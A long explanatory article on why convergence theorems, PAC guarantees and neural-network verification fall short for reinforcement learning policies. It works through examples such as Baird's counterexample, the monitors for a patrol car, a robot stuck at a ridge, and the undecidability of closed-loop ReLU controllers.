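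Zhang has not yet formalised rates of convergence, exploration that changes as the learner improves, or policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. *TorchLean* (2026), a Lean framework for neural networks, proves the basic properties of the Bellman equation for general state spaces, including continuous ones. These proofs do not show that a network trained in such a space will converge.

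### Why the theorems stop at neural networks

Correcting one entry in a table doesn't change the others, but a network uses the same weights for many states, so a correction in one state can create a larger error in another. Leemon Baird published the best-known example in 1995.

The usual textbook version has six upper states and one lower state. The policy to be evaluated always moves to the lower state and stays there. There are no rewards, so every true value is 0. The learner has eight weights and estimates the values as

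- 2wᵢ + w₈ for upper state i;
- w₇ + 2w₈ for the lower state.

Setting every weight to 0 would give the right answer. But suppose the upper estimates all equal U, the lower estimate is L, γ is 0.99, and the learner updates all seven states equally often. Each update pulls the upper estimates towards 0.99L. If U is lower than that, w₈ rises, and w₈ counts double in the lower state. One sweep over the seven states changes the estimates by

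- change in U = (α/7) · (−10U + 9.88L)
- change in L = (α/7) · (−12U + 11.83L)

If α = 0.01 and the estimates start at U = 3 and L = 12, the first sweep raises U to 3.13 and L to 12.15. In the long run, both estimates double about every 290 sweeps, and a smaller learning rate slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

The problem arises because the learner updates the upper states so often, although the evaluated policy would spend its time in the lower one. If the learner updated only the lower state, L would shrink towards 0. Linear TD learning avoids the problem by learning from runs of the evaluated policy. Q-learning cannot do this, because it estimates the value of the best actions while it is still trying others.

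The example rules out a convergence theorem that covers Q-learning with every kind of function approximation, but it does not show that deep Q-learning usually diverges. Narrower theorems remain possible. Zhang cites a 2025 result that Q-learning with linear features approaches a bounded set of weights, so the weights cannot grow forever, though they may never converge. Ghaffari (2024), in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, lists the lack of convergence guarantees among the main weaknesses of deep reinforcement learning in general.

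Approximation also undermines the proof that updates never make a policy worse. In the cell just below the dock, moving up is worth 0.989 to the delivery robot and moving down 0.802. If a network overestimates the value of moving down by 0.2, the robot moves down under the next policy, comes back up and repeats this forever, so the return from the start falls from 0.697 to 0.

### What to check before and after deployment

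van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA report, divide the work by when a team can do it. Before deployment, the team can prove convergence, because such a proof applies to any data. It can also test assumptions about the training data. If learning has finished and the policy is deterministic, it can check which action the policy takes in each state, and with a model of the environment it can check sequences of actions.

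If the system keeps learning after deployment, each update may invalidate the earlier checks. Van Wesel and Goodloe therefore suggest rechecking only the parts that have changed. This suits Q-learning with a table, which changes one entry at a time, but an update to a neural network can change its behaviour in every state. They also suggest monitoring whether the assumptions still hold and whether the system receives inputs unlike those in training.

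Van Wesel and Goodloe give the example of an automatic gearbox that uses Q-learning to learn when to change gear. Two of its eight requirements concern the learning algorithm, which should be guaranteed to converge and should have a bounded convergence rate. They propose to meet both requirements with general proofs, but warn that the guarantees may fail in practice.

The gearbox is not an MDP in the variables that the learner observes, so the 1992 theorem does not apply to it. The learner's state consists of the rounded speed, the engine speed in steps of 500 revolutions per minute, and the current gear. Its main reward depends on how long the car took to reach 30 metres per second, with a penalty if the car has not reached that speed after 40 seconds. Because the state does not include elapsed time, the same state and action can earn different rewards depending on what happened earlier.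 Two different speeds can also round to the same value but lead to different next states. Adding a clock to the state would fix the reward problem but make the table much larger.

### Three monitors for a patrol car

A team can also monitor a single training run. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, does this for the fictional police department's patrol car. Each state combines one of six hours with one of three locations, which gives 18 states. There are three choices in each state, so there are 54 state-action pairs. Each shift earns 0 to 3 points, depending on the severity of the crime the patrol spots.

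The first monitor measures the quality of learning. It records every transition, estimates the transition probabilities and rewards, and uses them to calculate the value V̂ of the current policy. It then estimates how far limited data could have distorted V̂. In the example, the property holds if, in all 18 states,

bias / V̂ < 0.05 and standard deviation / V̂ < 0.02

The formulas for the bias and standard deviation are approximations that improve as the least-visited pair gets more visits. They cannot be used until the car has tried all 54 pairs, so the monitor reports "unverified" until then. Trying every pair takes at least nine nights, because the midnight shift alone has nine pairs and the car can try only one of them per night. If the exploration policy never tries some pair, the monitor keeps reporting "unverified". In the simulated run, the true error was smaller than the estimated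 bias when the monitor first reported success.

The second monitor estimates the distance to the optimal policy as a ratio:

η(s) = V_π(s) / V_*(s)

It finds the policy that looks best on 5% of the data and estimates that policy's value from the other 95%. Using the same data for both would favour policies that looked good by chance. If the current policy is worth between 4.0 and 4.4 and the best between 5.0 and 5.5, η lies between 4.0/5.5 (0.73) and 4.4/5.0 (0.88). The department requires the lower limit to be at least 0.5 and the upper limit at least 0.7 in every state.

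These limits can be too optimistic because the policy found on 5% of the data may be worse than the true optimum, which would make the current policy look closer to optimal than it is. As with other claims of near-optimality, a reliable lower limit on η needs an upper bound on what any policy could achieve.

The third monitor predicts the time to learn, which here means the time needed to evaluate a given policy, not to find a good one. If the learner could update every state at once, each update would shrink the change from one table to the next by a factor of 1 − α(1 − γ). With α = 0.75 and γ = 0.5, this factor is 0.625. The values cannot exceed 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, so the first change is at most 6, and the number of updates needed to bring it below 0.05 is

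ln(6 / 0.05) / ln(1 / 0.625) ≈ 10.2

The patrol car updates only one state per shift. If the schedule brings it back to each relevant state once a night, it needs about six times as many shifts. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho report a prediction of 62 transitions, but the simulated system needed about 30. The prediction assumes that ten scattered visits to each state do as much as ten updates of the whole table, which is not true in general. With these settings, a change below 0.05 guarantees only that the remaining error is at most 0.05/0.375, or about 0.13.

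All three monitors require a finite list of states and actions, so they do not yet work for deep reinforcement learning with continuous states.

### Faults in the code

The patrol car's first monitor would not detect a programming error in the learner, because it calculates values from the recorded transitions and not from the learner's own table. A learner can also converge despite an error. Suppose a programmer forgets to multiply by γ in the delivery robot's update. Starting from zero, the table still converges, but the values of waiting and of moving towards the dock both approach 1, so with enough training they no longer favour moving. Comparing the table with the exact values on this small floor would reveal the error.

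Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests finds such errors. Engineers create "mutants" of a program by inserting small faults, then count how many mutants the tests detect. Ghaffari wrote a formal specification of Q-learning and related methods and derived tests from it. For three quarters of the learning programs, the tests detected 90% of the mutants. Almost half of all mutants failed generic tests that need no extra work from the programmer of a new application. The tests missed some faults, so passing them does not prove that the code matches the mathematics.

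Many real faults lie outside the learning algorithm. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, analysed 2,787 posts from GitHub and Stack Exchange, concentrating on problems that developers have when they use established libraries. The faults include

- a reward function that ignores some of the agent's possible behaviour;
- an unsuitable discount factor;
- too little training;
- starting every episode in the same state;
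- forcing a policy trained to act at random to act deterministically.

A convergence proof would not reveal a wrong reward or discount factor, because the algorithm would still find the best policy for the problem they define.

Thomas and colleagues turned these faults into 15 kinds of mutation and implemented eight of them. In four simulated environments, from balancing a pole to controlling a humanoid robot, their tool distinguished strong sets of test scenarios from weak ones much better than an earlier tool. Thomas and colleagues criticise another earlier approach for judging each mutant on a single training run, because training is random and a mutant may do badly by chance.

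Proof assistants could close part of the gap between theorem and program. However, CertRL's mathematics uses exact real numbers and simple definitions, while practical programs use floating-point arithmetic and fast matrix operations. Vajjha and colleagues point out that someone would have to prove that the matrix operations match the definitions.

### From the algorithm to one policy

The table shows what each theorem implies for a policy when training stops, assuming that the code is correct.

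| Theorem | What follows for the policy |
|---|---|
| Value iteration converges | If the last sweep changed no value by more than θ, the policy is within 2γθ/(1 − γ) of the best for the model |
| Policy iteration stops at an optimal policy | Once it has stopped, the policy is optimal for the model |
| Q-learning with a table converges | Nothing after any particular number of steps |
| Linear TD learning converges | Nothing after any particular number of steps; even in the limit, the estimated values may be wrong |

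For example, with γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.001, value iteration guarantees a policy whose value is within 0.018 of the best. The guarantee applies to the policy it returns because the algorithm has the whole model and can measure how far it is from a solution, whereas Q-learning has only samples. A PAC theorem would cover a policy after finite training, but only if the team can collect as many samples as the theorem requires.

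An optimal policy is optimal only for its reward and model. But a policy can be good even if no theorem covers how it was made, as with some of Gross's untrained taxi networks.

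## What no amount of sampling can establish

For discounted rewards, some learning algorithms have a PAC guarantee, so a team can calculate in advance how much training is enough. No algorithm can have such a guarantee in every environment for a goal like "the robot eventually docks", because a difference in one probability, too small to detect from the training data, can raise the chance of docking from 0 to 1.

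### What a PAC guarantee promises

The team chooses an accuracy ε and an error probability δ, for example 0.05 each. After N training steps, the algorithm must, with probability at least 95%, return a policy whose probability of meeting the requirement is within 0.05 of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the requirement, and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the team does not know them. The algorithm is sample-efficient if N grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

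Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a sample-efficient algorithm with this guarantee in every environment exists for an LTL requirement if and only if the requirement is finitary, meaning that for some fixed horizon H, the first H steps of any run settle whether the run meets it. "Docks within 200 steps" is finitary. "Eventually docks" and "never hits the shelf" are not, because after any number of steps, a robot that has not docked may still dock, and one that has not hit the shelf may still hit it. The theorem therefore rules out such an algorithm for safety requirements without a time limit as well as for liveness requirements.

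### A robot stuck in front of its dock

In the earlier two-state model, the robot is either near the dock or docked. Suppose it must cross a ridge in the floor to dock, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If p is 0, the robot never docks. If p is 0.000002, it docks with probability 1, although it needs 500,000 attempts on average.

The team watches a million attempts, and all of them fail. If p is 0.000002, this happens with probability 0.999998^1,000,000, or about 0.135, so the team cannot rule out that value at 95% confidence. It can rule out only values above about 0.000003. The remaining values include 0, at which the robot never docks, and positive values, at which it is certain to dock eventually. More failures would lower the limit on p but could never exclude every value above 0.

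A deadline removes this jump. The probability of docking within 1,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^1000, which is 0 if p is 0 and about 0.003 if p is 0.000003. The million failures therefore show that the probability of docking by the deadline is at most about 0.003.

The robot in this example has no choice of action, so the difficulty arises even when checking a fixed policy. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same point about reaching a goal without a deadline: finite samples cannot rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability.

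Tests can still give a bound in one direction for some properties. A lower bound on the robot's success rate in test episodes is also a lower bound on the probability that it eventually docks, because longer episodes could only add successes. But without further assumptions, the tests give no upper bound below 1. Collisions in the tests give an upper bound on the probability that the robot never hits the shelf, but collision-free tests give no lower bound above 0. For "returns to the dock again and again", tests alone give neither bound. A robot that has worked for a million shifts may still have a 0.000002 chance of breaking down for good in each shift, which would make an eventual breakdown certain.

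### Two environments that look the same

To extend the problem to learning, suppose the stuck robot can push left or right. In one environment, each left push has probability p of getting it onto the dock, and each right push has probability p of dropping it into a gap where it stays forever. In the other environment, the two directions are swapped. All other pushes leave the robot where it is. In each environment, the best policy gets the robot onto the dock with probability one, but the robot must know which way to push.

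Until a push moves the robot, the two environments produce identical data. Any policy's probabilities of docking in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be within 0.05 of the best in both. If no push has moved the robot during training, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least one half in at least one environment. The probability that N pushes all leave the robot in place is (1 − p)^N. To keep the probability of failure to at most δ, the algorithm needs

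N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 2,302 pushes if p is 0.001 and about 768,000 if p is 0.000003. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, although the numbers of states and actions stay the same. No fixed N is therefore enough for every p, even if the team gives up on sample efficiency.

The same construction works for every requirement that is not finitary. Yang and colleagues prove that each such requirement has a loop that gives one verdict if repeated forever, but leaving it at any point can still give the other. For "eventually docks", the loop is pushing without success, and for "never hits the shelf", it is driving around safely. The proof builds two environments around this loop, so that meeting the requirement is equivalent to reaching the dock in the example. The result holds even if the learner can try any action in any state without first having to reach that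 state.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved a narrower result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, that no PAC algorithm covers all safety requirements. The theorem by Yang and colleagues goes further and identifies exactly which LTL requirements are learnable.

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm. In one environment like the example, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and counted a policy as successful if it was within 0.1 of the best. With enough samples, the algorithms almost always succeeded, but the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. The formula above gives a minimum of 16 samples when p is 0.1 and 1,609 when p is 0.001. In practice, a team does not know p, so it cannot tell which minimum applies.

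The theorem concerns learning in an unknown environment. It does not affect proofs from a given model, such as the supermartingale certificates, because the model already specifies which transitions are possible. It also does not imply that training usually produces bad policies. A learned policy may well be optimal, but the training data alone cannot guarantee its optimality in every environment.

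### What changes the answer

The table shows what the million failed attempts to cross the ridge establish if the team changes the requirement or adds an assumption.

| Change or assumption | Conclusion at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| None | The robot eventually docks with probability 0 or 1 |
| It must dock within 1,000 attempts | It succeeds with probability at most about 0.003 |
| Docking earns 1, discounted by 0.999 per attempt | The expected return is at most about 0.003 |
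| p is either 0 or at least 0.001 | The robot never docks |
| Crossing the ridge is possible | The robot docks with probability one |

The last two rows show opposite conclusions drawn from the same data. Which conclusion is correct depends on whether the assumption is true, and the million failures are consistent with either conclusion.

Deadlines and discounts both work because events far in the future hardly affect the result. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) turned this into a general condition, uniform continuity, in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. They treat an objective as a function that scores each infinite run. The objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

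The discounted return meets this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two runs that agree for H steps differ in return by at most γ^H/(1 − γ). To keep the difference to at most 0.01, H must be at least 66 if γ is 0.9 and at least 917 if γ is 0.99. "Eventually docks" fails the condition because it scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two runs can agree for any number of steps and still differ in score by 1. A requirement with only these two scores is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary, so the condition agrees with the 2021 theorem.

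Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. Their algorithm cuts runs off at a suitable horizon and then uses an existing method for tasks of fixed length. This theorem assumes that the exact score of an infinite run is available. A second theorem needs only a program that calculates the score to any desired accuracy, and also guarantees that the computation is finite. Neither theorem requires N to be polynomial, so training could still take impractically long.

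The results settled the question for three objectives that researchers already used. One replaces "eventually" with an operator that expires after a random time. If it expires with probability 0.001 at each step, the stuck robot's chance of success is again at most about 0.003. Another uses discounted rewards from a reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards according to what has happened so far. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result, that a policy that receives its task as a finite automaton is PAC-learnable if the underlying environment is.

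### What discounting gives up

A discounted objective can rank the wrong policy higher. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut that docks it at the next step with probability 0.9 but otherwise wrecks it. On the safe route, each attempt docks it with probability 0.001 and a failed attempt only delays it, so it eventually docks with probability 1. But with a reward of 1 for docking and γ = 0.99, the shortcut has an expected discounted return of 0.9 and the safe route only 0.091.

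Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the value of the safe route to 0.909, just enough to make it the better choice. But if each attempt on the safe route succeeds with probability 0.0001 instead, its value is only 0.50, and the shortcut is better again. The right γ therefore depends on the success probability, which the team does not know.

Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of the goal into discounted rewards preserves the best policies for every set of transition probabilities, even if the rewards depend on the whole history. Any suitable reward function must give immediate docking a higher return than never docking, by some margin. With discounting, almost all of the return comes from the first t steps, for some t. If the safe route is so slow that the robot almost never docks within t steps, its return is close to that of never docking, so a shortcut with a success probability slightly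 below 1 earns more. A similar argument applies to safety.

Long-run average rewards avoid this problem. If the robot earns 1 at every step after it first docks, its expected average reward equals its probability of eventually docking. For "never hits the shelf", it earns 1 at every step until a collision. But Alur and colleagues show that no such translation exists for "returns to the dock infinitely often" if the reward machine observes only whether the robot is at the dock. For example, if each visit earns 1, a robot that returns every 1,000 steps forever averages 0.001, which is less than the 0.09 expected from a robot that returns every ten steps with probability 0.9 but otherwise breaks down at the start. Other machines of this kind have the same weakness, because they have finite memory and the gaps between visits can be arbitrarily long.

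*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solved this with a reward machine that also tracks the environment's states and the robot's actions. If the possible transitions are known, the machine can list sets of states in which the robot meets the requirement by always taking a particular action in each state. It gives the full reward only if the robot eventually stays in one of these sets and takes only those actions. The full construction also works if the possible transitions are unknown.

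The machine needs memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. Unless the reward depends on the past, a car that visits once and then circles elsewhere has the same long-run average reward as one that circles there from the start.

Even a correct translation does not restore the PAC guarantee, because the average reward jumps in the same way. If the stuck robot earns 1 per step after docking, its long-run average reward is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 0.000002. The translation therefore gives an algorithm that finds the best policies only in the limit of infinite training.

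### Knowing something about the environment

The team can keep the original requirement if it knows a lower bound on every possible transition's probability. If that bound is 0.001, then 2,995 failures in a row show at 95% confidence that the robot cannot cross the ridge. But if the probability of crossing, p, is 0.000002, that conclusion is wrong. The same 2,995 failures would still occur with probability 0.994. The bound has to come from knowledge of the floor and the wheels, since samples cannot establish it.

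Alternatively, the team may know the transition graph, which shows the possible transitions but not their probabilities. For the original ridge, the team can answer the question from the graph alone. If crossing the ridge can lead either to the dock or into the gap, the team also has to estimate how often each happens. To be accurate within 0.05 at 95% confidence, it needs to see about 740 crossings, which takes about 370 million attempts on average when p = 0.000002. The team can keep sampling until it has seen enough crossings, but it cannot say in advance how long that will take.

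*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. For a fixed policy, T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run enters a group of states it will never leave and visits every state in that group twice. By then, the run's long-term behaviour is usually clear. For the robot at the ridge with p = 0.000003 and ε = 0.05, T is about a million steps. For an MDP, T is the longest such time under any policy without memory.

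Given T, their algorithm treats every action it has not sampled often enough as certain to succeed, which encourages the policy to try it. The algorithm stops when the policy can no longer reach such an action within T steps. The number of samples is polynomial in T and the other parameters, but the constants are large. In one test, an agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid while avoiding a trap. The combined model had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state just to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program finished in about 40 minutes. Every policy Perez and colleagues saw it return was optimal, so many fewer samples would probably be enough.

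If the team does not know T, it can calculate an upper limit from the smallest transition probability, but that limit can be far too high. In the grid test, the smallest probability is 0.2 and the formula gives a limit of about 22 billion steps, although the true value of T is 19.

Other work restricts the environment or measures its difficulty differently. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends PAC learning to games between players, using a quantity called the expected conditional distance. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers environments without maximal end components, which are groups of states where some policy could stay forever. At the ridge, this restriction would exclude p = 0 from the start.

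### Guessing the missing number

If nobody knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities, an algorithm can guess one and keep lowering it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k. It also sets both ε and δ to 1/2^k and collects as many samples as a PAC guarantee would require under that assumption.

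The guess is eventually low enough, and from then on each stage has a real PAC guarantee. Later, ε becomes smaller than the gap between the best and next-best deterministic policies without memory, so any such policy within ε of the best must be optimal. The error probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

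This is stronger than ordinary convergence, in which the policies may keep improving without ever becoming optimal, and stronger than a 2025 result on regret-free learning, which allows infinitely many policies that are not optimal. Optimal policies appeared quickly in experiments on standard benchmarks.

The algorithm does not report when it has reached the decisive stage, because that stage depends on the smallest transition probability, p, and the gap between policies, which are both unknown. If p = 0.000002, the guess for p is not low enough until stage 19. A team that stops at stage 15 has no guarantee for its policy, and its data may not show that the guess was still too high.

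## Limits set by network size, models of the world and written requirements

Even with a finished policy and an exact model of its environment, a team may be unable to prove that the policy reaches its goal, because the computation can take too long and, for some systems, may never finish. A successful proof covers only the modeled environment and the requirement the team wrote down.

### Why one decision is already hard to check

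A network without activation functions is easy to verify because the question reduces to linear programming, which computers solve quickly (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026). ReLUs make verification hard because they let a network compute logic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Reluplex* by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause.

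Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If all three parts are 0, y is 0, and if at least one is 1, y is 1, because the ReLU removes any surplus. The network adds up the y values. For a formula with 50 clauses, the verifier then has to determine whether any input produces an output of 50, and such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which makes the verification problem NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that can do this, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

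The translation also has to exclude inputs such as 0.5, which represent neither true nor false. The part of the 2017 proof that should do this accepts, as printed, every input between 0 and 1. The theorem still holds, because the verifier can require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0, which holds only when x is 0 or 1. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) credits Sälzer and Lange with later repairs to the proof.

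Verification remains hard even for simpler networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove it for networks with a single input and only four neurons per layer, if the number of layers can grow. They encode all the true and false values in one number, using the base-4 digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. These digits leave gaps between the codes, which are necessary because the network's output cannot jump from one value to another. Networks with one neuron per layer are easy to verify, but the difficulty for those with two or three per layer is still unknown.

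These results concern the worst case. A solver that tries both sides of every ReLU faces up to 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Their solver still proved several properties because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search.

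### Finding every bad input

To repair a policy, an engineer needs to know where it fails. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate a requirement is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. The proof reuses the translation above, which gives each solution its own violating input. Counting violations is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, since a count above zero shows that one does. If the inputs are real numbers, there may be infinitely many violations, so the engineer needs the regions that contain them instead of a count. Marzari and colleagues note that computing these regions exactly is also #P-hard.

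A July 2026 survey compares an exact method with faster ones that find only part of the unsafe region. PREMAP encloses parts of the region with linear bounds, while RF-ProVe uses sampling and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (avoiding other aircraft) | 100% in 6,352 s | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | Not reported | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
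| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | Not reported | 75.1% in 85 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin (joining a formation) | Not reported | 78.7% in 656 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times faster than the exact method. Finding 90% of the unsafe region is enough for choosing new training data. But a guard that blocked only the regions RF-ProVe found would leave almost a tenth of the unsafe region unblocked. The survey's first author also helped develop RF-ProVe, so an independent comparison would be useful.

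All these tests concern single decisions by small ReLU networks. Marzari and colleagues could not make a similar comparison for behaviour over many steps, because the field has no standard benchmark for it. They attribute the lack of a benchmark to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. The 4.5-hour proof for the congestion controller Aurora and the 5.7-hour proof for the docking spacecraft concern different systems and requirements, so their times do not show which method is better.

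### From one step to an endless run

Landers and Doryab explain that chaining makes verification much harder because verifying t decisions by a network with n nodes is like verifying one network with t·n nodes, so the worst case grows from 2ⁿ to 2^(t·n) cases. For Aurora, five copies of a 48-neuron network give 240 ReLUs and up to 1.8 × 10⁷² cases. The solver still finished, but doubling the number of steps squares the worst-case number of cases.

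If the number of steps has no limit, there may be no algorithm at all. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this by building a network that works as a computer. They start from a two-counter machine, a very simple kind of computer with only three instructions besides "stop":

- add 1 to a counter;
- subtract 1 from a counter, unless it is 0;
- jump to a given line of the program if a counter is 0.

These instructions are enough to run any program, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop. The state of the machine is three numbers, the current line p and the two counters. The network takes these numbers and returns their values after one instruction. To do this, it has to recognise which line it is on. One formula that does so for line ℓ is

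ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2 · ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

which is 1 if p equals ℓ and 0 for every other whole number. The environment simply returns the network's output as the next input. If the goal is to reach the line "stop", the closed loop reaches it exactly when the program stops. So no algorithm can decide for every network of this kind whether it eventually reaches its goal, even with only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

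The team can simulate the system from a known starting state and will see it reach the goal if it ever does. If it never does, the simulation keeps running, and no general method can confirm that it will run forever.

One objection is that the counters can grow without limit, while a robot's position and speed cannot. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, shows that limits on the state do not help with the related question of stability. The proof uses systems of the form x′ = sat(Ax), where x is a list of numbers, A is a matrix and sat replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. After one step, every number lies between −1 and 1. Yet by an earlier theorem of Blondel and colleagues, no algorithm can decide for every A whether the system is stable, with every run converging to 0. ReLUs can compute this function exactly:

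sat(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1

Löfberg credits Korda with proving that stability is also undecidable for linear systems controlled by ReLU networks. Whether a system ever reaches a target exactly can be undecidable even when its state is just two numbers. *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes a result by Moore that no algorithm can always decide whether a point in the plane ever reaches the origin under a given piecewise affine map. ReLU networks also compute piecewise affine functions.

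These proofs assume numbers with unlimited precision. A digital controller with a digital model of its environment has finitely many states, so its runs must eventually repeat, and an algorithm could in principle check every run. But a state of four 32-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to check one by one.

Undecidability means that any sound verifier will fail to give an answer for some systems, however much time it has. Proofs for particular systems, such as the spacecraft's certificate, are still possible.

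### Policies with memory, teams and transformers

Most verifiers assume that the policy's action depends only on its current input. A recurrent network also keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers summarising its past inputs. To verify one of its decisions, the engineer must know which hidden states can occur. Suppose one number is 1 if the robot's last turn was to the left, and another is 1 if it was to the right. They can never both be 1. But a verifier that only restricts each number to between 0 and 1 will include that case, and it may report a failure that no real history can produce. The drainage pump had the same problem with the counter value 3, which an invariant excluded. A trained network's hidden state may contain hundreds of numbers with no clear meaning, so a suitable invariant is much harder to find. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem. Existing methods either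 replace the network with a finite machine, which can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state, or assume known dynamics.

The number of combined states in a team grows exponentially with the number of agents. On the delivery robot's floor, which has eight free cells, five robots have up to 32,768 combinations of positions and ten have about a billion. Marzari and colleagues define a team violation as one in which at least one agent makes a forbidden decision, which lets engineers check the agents separately and in parallel. But a team can fail to make progress even if no agent makes a forbidden decision. If two robots meet in a corridor and each waits for the other to pass, neither arrives, though each decision is reasonable. Another open question in the survey is when separate checks are enough to guarantee the team's behaviour.

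Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are also harder to verify, for two reasons. First, a solver can split each ReLU into two linear cases, but it can't do the same for attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each earlier input gets. Attention uses exponentials and multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, so no finite list of linear cases reproduces it exactly. Verifiers have to use approximate bounds, which may be too loose to prove anything. Second, the length of the input varies, and a proof for histories of 100 steps does not cover histories of 101. The only transformer entry in the survey's table of tools covers the robustness of single decisions, and the table marks it as not ready for reinforcement learning.

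### When the model is slightly wrong

In the earlier example of a certificate, the system was x′ = 0.8x, starting at 1, and the goal was |x| ≤ 0.1. The certificate |x| fell by at least 0.02 at every step outside the goal, which proved that the system arrives. Suppose the floor slopes slightly, so that the real system is

x′ = 0.8x + 0.03

After 11 steps, when the model predicts arrival, x is still about 0.22. It then approaches 0.15 and never reaches the goal. The proof is correct but assumes a level floor.

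If the team knows that the model's error is at most d at each step, the proof can allow for it. Here |x| still falls by at least 0.02 − d, so the proof holds for any d below 0.02. More generally, if the certificate V must fall by ε at each step in the model, and V changes by at most L when the state changes by 1, then the real fall is at least ε − L·d. In the docking certificate of Mandal and colleagues, ε was 10⁻⁷, so even if V changed by only 1 per metre, the proof would cover an error of at most a tenth of a micrometre per step in the spacecraft's predicted position.

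A certificate that allows for errors can also give a very pessimistic bound. With d = 0.015, the guaranteed fall in the example is only 0.005 and the deadline grows to 180 steps. Calculating the set of all states the system could be in after each step gives a tighter bound. After 17 steps, x must lie between about −0.05 and 0.096 whatever the errors were, so the system is in the goal. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calculates such sets for neural network policies with noise in both the sensors and the dynamics. Its bounds were ten times tighter than those of an earlier method and took half the time to compute. Over long runs, the sets can still become too large to be useful.

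For systems with chance, a robust model such as an interval MDP covers wrong probabilities but not missing events. Suppose the delivery robot's wheels also have a 0.001 probability of jamming for good on each move, and nobody has included jamming in the model. The effect depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Model without jamming | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return from the start | 0.697 | 0.695 |
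| Probability of docking once | 1 | 0.996 |
| Probability of returning to the dock again and again, forever | 1 | 0 |

A small error in the model barely affects a discounted return, but it can make a claim about endless behaviour false. The range for the probability of slipping makes no difference because a slip only delays the robot.

A monitor can detect some errors that nobody expected. On the sloping floor, the model predicts that x will be 0.8 after the first step, but the robot measures 0.83. This error of 0.03 is more than the proof allows, so the monitor can raise an alarm at once if the sensors are accurate enough. If every measured error has stayed below 0.02, the proof's assumption has held so far.

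*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) recommends monitoring a learning system for warning signs and moving it to a fail-safe state if it cannot adjust safely, while accepting that this may reduce what the system can do. Stopping may be enough to meet a requirement to avoid collisions, but a delivery robot that stops has not made its delivery, so it also needs a backup controller or a person who can finish the job.

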